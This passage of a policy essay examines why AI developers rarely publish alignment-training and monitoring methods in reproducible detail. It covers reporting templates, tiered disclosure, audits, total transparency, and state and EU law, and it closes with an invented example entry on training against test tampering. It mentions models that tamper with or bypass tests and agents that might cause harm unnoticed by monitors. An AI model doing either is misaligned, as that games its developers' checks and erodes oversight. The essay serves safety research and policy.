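The sample is small, and the researchers found participants through personal contacts, so it may over-represent people who are willing to talk about their companies. That bias would probably make the industry look more open than it is. The interviews show that people who work with the data believe a company would lose its lead by sharing, but they do not show that this would happen.

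AI companies have been more willing to describe their failures, as Anthropic did with its faulty computer-use environments, but a written description reveals much less than the underlying data. If AI developers were asked to pool raw transcripts the way airlines pool flight data, they would probably raise the same objections as the car companies. The transcripts would reveal how a company builds its training environments and detects misbehaviour, and a competitor could train a model on them. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that car companies build shared simulations of dangerous situations, so that others could learn from them without seeing the original recordings.

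### How closely AI developers resemble nuclear operators

Nuclear power goes furthest of these industries in sharing methods, but its operators have less to lose by sharing. A plant does not win customers from another by being safer, because the electricity is the same. Some utilities now compete in the same markets, and according to the NRC report, they still share safety information but keep market data private. AI developers compete on the results of their alignment training, so the nuclear example is a better guide to sharing monitors than to sharing training methods.

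Nuclear operators also face outside pressure that AI developers do not. One regulator licenses all their plants, and a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, makes them share the cost of claims from a very large accident. Devanney argues that this arrangement led the industry to create INPO, and that a plant would find it almost impossible to get insurance without joining. This is one blogger's view of the utilities' motives, but INPO confirms that its evaluations affect insurance rates. AI developers have no common insurer to charge them more for a bad review, and no US regulator licenses their models.

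The two industries are more alike in that companies fear each other's accidents. INPO's founders believed that a single disaster could ruin every nuclear company, and AI developers have similar reasons to worry. Yet this fear does not persuade every company to join a standards body. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to another said it was too early to commit before knowing how the regulator would oversee small reactors. INPO was in talks with many other newcomers, so more may join. But if new nuclear companies hesitate, smaller AI developers may also hesitate to join a standards body founded by three leading ones.

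After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the oil industry had to decide whether to copy INPO. The presidential commission that investigated the spill presented INPO as a model and titled one chapter of its report *Safety is not proprietary*. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* pointed out that only 26 utilities owned US reactors, whereas oil had many more companies, a wider range of technology and executives who worried about exposing proprietary techniques. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* added that joint action raised greater antitrust concerns for oil companies than for regulated utilities. The oil industry settled on a Center for Offshore Safety, where outside auditors assess each company's safety programme. Frontier AI developers are few, like the nuclear utilities, but they share the oil companies' worries about secrets and antitrust law.

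## What would make the documents useful

Proposals for making system cards and risk reports more useful range from checklists for reporting test results to a plan that would open almost all AI research to the public. Some would make the information public, while others would give the most useful details only to governments or auditors.

### Reporting templates

Templates are the most modest proposal because they specify what a complete document contains but let each company decide whether to write one. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a template for reporting evaluations, the tests that developers and outsiders use to find out what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators would report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They would also justify their choices and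 state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

The researchers used the template to score 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025. They gave each component 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account. The average score was 0.86. Evaluators usually described the scope of a test (1.25), but rarely their access and resources (0.35), and almost never how the company had selected and paid them (0.15). Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 had the highest average (1.44), while Google's card for Gemma 2, released in the same month, averaged 0.56.

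STREAM, a standard from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, is narrower and more detailed. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) on chemical and biological weapons risks, and has 28 criteria in six groups:

- Relevance: the danger that the test concerns, the result that would confirm it or rule it out, and a sample question with an answer.
- Construction and grading: the number and type of questions, the scoring method, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed.
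- Elicitation, meaning the effort to get a model's best performance: the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the techniques the testers used.
- Performance: the scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and any ablations.
- Baseline: how well people did on the same test, or another point of comparison.
- Interpretation: the conclusion, what would have disproved it, how future models might perform, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any disagreements.

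*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three system cards from the spring of 2025, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. In the card for o3, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test of Claude Opus 4, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen criteria were partly met by at least one company, so all three companies could have improved by copying the others. No company met the remaining seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what would disprove the conclusion.

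One of the tests, on troubleshooting virology experiments, shows how a small omission can mislead a reader. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which created the test, recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI published its card before SecureBio made that recommendation, but a reader who saw only the first pair of scores would have missed a real improvement.

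Several of STREAM's fields resemble what an engineer needs to rebuild a training method. They include the grading model, any changes to it, how well it agrees with people, and the ablations. But these fields apply to the grader that scores a test. Neither STREAM nor the other templates have fields for the grader used to train a model, the data mix, or the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm.

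General advice on disclosure has the same focus. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators document their metrics, datasets and test protocols. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, experts want benchmark results, survey data, forecasts and the results of simulated attacks, so that outsiders can evaluate companies' safety claims.

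A completed STREAM form could still help a competitor that has rebuilt a safety method check whether it got the same effect. If the form gave enough detail, the competitor could run the original test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even this may fail, because the original test may have used private questions, private software or an unreleased version of the model.

### Complete forms and weak tests

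*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects published test results and fills in a template automatically. By June 2026 the software held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. The researchers checked whether each result came with the few settings needed to rerun the test. For most tests, these were only the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, test and metric.

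In 180 cases where a developer and an outside group both reported the same test of the same model, the developers reported none of the basic test settings, while the outside groups reported an average of 16.6 percent. Differences in setup may explain why three organizations' scores for GPT-5 on one mathematics test ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 percent.

The study also found that the software could fill in only 10.7 percent of the fields for the median benchmark. This low figure probably reflects gaps in the software's sources as well as gaps in what evaluators publish. The software relies on automatically generated descriptions, which existed for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description were 93 percent complete and the others 11 percent.

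Ghosh and colleagues warn that developers could use a high completeness score for "safetywashing", presenting thorough paperwork as proof of a rigorous test, so they give no grades and set no passing score. This could happen because all three templates measure only how well evaluators report their work. For example, under the scoring rules that Staufer and colleagues used, evaluators would get full marks for the component on review if they stated that nobody had reviewed their test and explained why.

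A template for training methods would have the same weakness, since a company could fill in every field for a method that barely works. But a competitor that tried the method would find this out, whereas readers of a test report often can't run the test themselves.

### Evidence transparency

Cotra proposes evidence transparency as a norm for conclusions about risk. The norm does not list specific fields to report. Cotra expects it to help companies learn from one another, among other benefits.

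One benefit is that scientists outside the companies could take a full part in discussions about standards. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they have much less to gain from faster development than company employees do. Cotra therefore thinks that standards written with their help would balance safety and speed differently.

Outsiders could also judge the evaluators if evaluators published their evidence and explained their analysis. When an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers cannot distinguish a careful investigation from a superficial one, and a company could choose an evaluator that it expects to be lenient. Given the evidence and analysis, other scientists could check whether the verdict is justified. They would still have to trust that the evaluator is not lying, but they would no longer have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

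Cotra concedes that staff time and redactions limit how far anyone can follow the norm. The Hugging Face investigation, for example, left out its prompts and code. That omission matters more to an engineer who wants to run the same search than to a scientist, who can still use the published passages and counts to dispute the investigators' interpretation.

The norm therefore does more for the two further benefits than for the first. If a company claims that a new training method reduced cheating, the evidence includes the test, the ablations and perhaps the failed attempts. Publishing these would fill some of the worst gaps in current system cards. But a company could follow the norm in good faith and still leave out the wording of the grader's instructions and the mixing ratio, because the claim does not depend on them.

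### Different versions for different readers

In 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to be open with the public unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*). They also promised to share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. Proposals for tiered disclosure are attempts to settle who should receive which information.

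*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, proposes three tiers of disclosure. The public would receive the main findings, the method of analysis, public benchmark results and the study's limitations. Trusted networks would also receive detailed evaluation methods and complete threat descriptions. Companies would share training data, private datasets and specific vulnerabilities only in private. If companies applied the same tiers to alignment training, a competitor in a trusted network might learn how a method works without getting the data behind it.

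*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting system that includes competitors. Developers would file reports with governments and receive other developers' reports in return. Independent experts would see about as much as the developers do.

| Information | Governments | Contributing developers and independent experts |
|---|---|---|
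| Detailed explanation of alignment techniques | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring procedures | Yes | Yes |
| Test results and incidents, including near misses | Yes | Yes |
| Reward functions and human feedback | Yes | No |
| Collection and filtering of training data | Yes | No |
| Computing power | Yes | No |

Of the tiered proposals, this one would help a competitor most with monitoring, because a full description of a company's procedures could include the monitor's instructions and alarm threshold. It would help much less with alignment training, because the lower half of the table contains much of what an engineer needs to rebuild it. Kolt and colleagues write that an advanced alignment technique both reduces risk and makes a model more capable, so it is unclear whether the details should go to other developers or only to governments.

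The proposed reciprocity rule addresses the problem that each company benefits from its competitors' disclosures whether or not it makes any of its own. But a company could qualify for the exchange by filing vague reports, so the exchange would also need a minimum standard for contributions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone cannot justify trust in AI companies, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes giving auditors secure access to a company's models, training processes, records and staff. The auditors would give their full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version.

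The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second level is the paper's near-term goal for leading developers. At that level, auditors have more access to non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

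Competitors would not receive the full report, so they could not reproduce any safety practices from it. They might still benefit indirectly, because the auditors would compare each company with the industry's best practices and make recommendations. An auditing firm that had examined five companies' monitoring systems could tell a sixth company that its system misses too much. Inspectors of American nuclear plants pass on experience in much the same way. How much an AI auditor could explain to the sixth company would depend on its confidentiality agreements with the other five.

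METR wants the public to have more of the evidence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to answer questions about three subjects:

- Alignment: what incidents inside a company reveal about its models, and whether training may be hiding worse problems.
- Control: whether the company's own AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
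- Acceleration: how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

METR thinks investigators should have much deeper access after a serious incident. The Decoder reports that investigators would run every model involved, reconstruct the incident from complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. They would also try to trace the misbehaviour to the training runs that reinforced it, and assess whether the company's planned fix would remove the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

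A published account of such an investigation would be very valuable to other developers because it would connect a failure with its cause and a repair. However, the redactions might well include the settings used in the repair.

### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, would go much further. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree to jointly regulate the most advanced AI development, so that neither has to fear the other is cutting corners. The plan depends on what the group calls total research transparency.

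Cotra describes the idea on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Roughly, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code, model designs and the curves showing how performance improves with scale, and could run any experiment a researcher can run. Model weights would stay secret, even from the researchers, as would customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information. The plan would also keep some datasets and hyperparameters hidden, and would limit how much data could leave the computing centres so that nobody could smuggle out a model.

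Cotra's argument for total transparency draws on METR's experience with its questionnaire. Under total transparency, scientists would not have to explain in advance why they need a piece of information, and they could discuss it with anyone from the first day. Checking whether a company follows a rule would be almost trivial, because people could look for themselves. Rules could also be less precise, because competitors' researchers, who have the most relevant expertise, would notice when a company violated the spirit of a rule. A company would also find it much harder to train a secret loyalty into a model that governments or armies rely on.

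A competitor could probably rebuild most safety methods under these conditions. Its engineers could read the grader's instructions in the code, see the experiments that failed, and run any ablation that the original researchers had skipped. The hidden datasets would be less of an obstacle, because outsiders could pay for computing time in the same centres and experiment there.

Cotra concedes that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies into "essentially wiping out their ludicrously valuable IP", and that the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. Cotra thinks the world will more likely have to settle for a limited system built on outside auditors, and especially favors placing evaluators inside companies. The plan's designers add that if companies could not keep results private, they might avoid research that could embarrass them.

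The transparency also depends on the rest of the plan. The designers guess, very roughly, that about two thirds of algorithmic advances would leak to secret projects, compared with about a seventh under the strictest secrecy they considered. They accept this leakage because the treaty would limit how many dangerous new advances anyone makes. If companies published everything without such limits, they would give their best training methods to developers that take few precautions. This is the most serious reason to withhold complete recipes today.

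### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report. In the framework, a developer describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally gets around oversight. The transparency report must summarize the developer's risk assessments and their results. A developer can redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

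A company could meet these requirements without explaining how to build its monitor or train its model. Another California law, AB 2013, covers training data but requires only a high-level summary of the datasets.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The law allows them to redact trade secrets. A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will start in 2028. An audit can show whether a company follows its framework, but a competitor can learn a method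 from the audit only if the auditor publishes a description of that method.

The European Union requires the most detail. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document their training methods, their main design choices and the reasons for them, what their models are designed to optimize, their data and their computing power. For the most capable models, they must also document alignment and fine-tuning. Developers give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The public gets a summary of the training data.

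Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act send the AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards of each of their most capable models. If publication is needed to manage the risks, they also publish a summary, from which they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. In 2025, Staufer and colleagues compared 21 laws, standards and company policies against their evaluation template. The Act and a draft of the code, taken together, were the only regulation that covered every component. But because the template concerns evaluations, a report could cover every component without giving a competitor a training method.

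None of these laws requires a company to publish a method in enough detail for a competitor to reproduce it, and companies have not asked for such a rule. Anthropic's legislative proposal, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, would require large developers to write and follow a framework for assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks.

European law already requires developers that offer models in the EU to maintain a description of their alignment training, so researchers' lack of time to write is a weaker explanation for the missing detail. Outsiders do not know how thorough these descriptions are, but a company that wanted to publish more could start from its own.

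### A worked entry

Suppose a system card contains the sentence "We added targeted training environments that discourage the model from tampering with tests." An engineer elsewhere would learn that the company considered the problem worth some effort, but not how to address it. The table gives an example of what the company could write instead. All the details in it are invented.

| Field | Illustrative entry | Publish at little cost? |
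|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop the model from editing, deleting or bypassing tests that its code fails | Yes |
| Source of the data | 6,000 coding tasks built from public software. In half of them, one test contradicts the written instructions, so no honest solution can pass | Yes, with ten sample tasks. The full set is costly to give away |
| Grader's rule | On a sound task, 1 point if all tests pass and the model left them alone. On a contradictory task, 1 point if the model reports the contradiction and left the tests alone. Otherwise 0 | Yes |
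| Grader's exact prompt | Two pages of instructions for the model that inspects the file changes | No. Share it privately |
| Mixing ratio | 4 percent of coding episodes | Yes, because it does not reveal the rest of the mix |
| Stage and type of model | The last fifth of reinforcement learning, on a model that reasons before it answers. The grader cannot see the chain of thought | Yes |
| Computing power | 2 percent of the total for that stage | Yes, as a share. The total is sensitive |
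| Intermediate figures | The grader agreed with human reviewers on 94 of 100 episodes. A quarter of the way through, the tampering rate had fallen from 12 to 6 percent | Yes |
| Ablation | With sound tasks only, the tampering rate fell from 12 to 9 percent. With both kinds, it fell to 2 percent | Yes |
| Failure | A first version used only contradictory tasks. The model then reported contradictions in 18 percent of sound tasks | Yes, once the company has fixed it |
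| Test of success | 400 new tasks, written by a separate team after training. The share of sound tasks that the model solved honestly stayed at 71 percent | Yes, except for the tasks themselves while they are in use |

The other developer would write its own tasks and grader prompt. Before spending much on training, its engineers would compare their grader with human reviewers on 100 episodes. If the two agreed on only 70, the engineers would know to fix the prompt first. If the tampering rate then stopped falling at 9 percent, the ablation would suggest that their contradictory tasks were not working, perhaps because the model failed to notice the contradictions. Without those figures, they might conclude that the whole method was useless.

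A competitor that follows the entry might not get the same effect. Its model may tamper with tests in ways that these tasks do not cover, and the engineers who built the original may have relied on judgement they never wrote down. But the competitor could make a fair attempt and know how to interpret a failure.

The "yes" marks depend on how the method affects the company's products. This method would also make a coding model more attractive to customers, so the company might prefer to wait until its next model is out before publishing even the grader's rule. It would keep the other 5,990 tasks private, partly so that they don't end up in later models' training data.

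Publishing an entry for a monitor would do the company less commercial harm but require more care about security. Besides the figures on coverage and detection that the GovAI study recommends, the company could publish the number of false alarms per thousand transcripts, the computing power the monitor uses and the designs that failed. It would share the current prompt and alarm threshold only with other developers' safety teams, and publish them once it had replaced them. A competitor could use the public part to decide whether the design was worth trying and to compare its own version with the original. With the private part, it could build the monitor in days.
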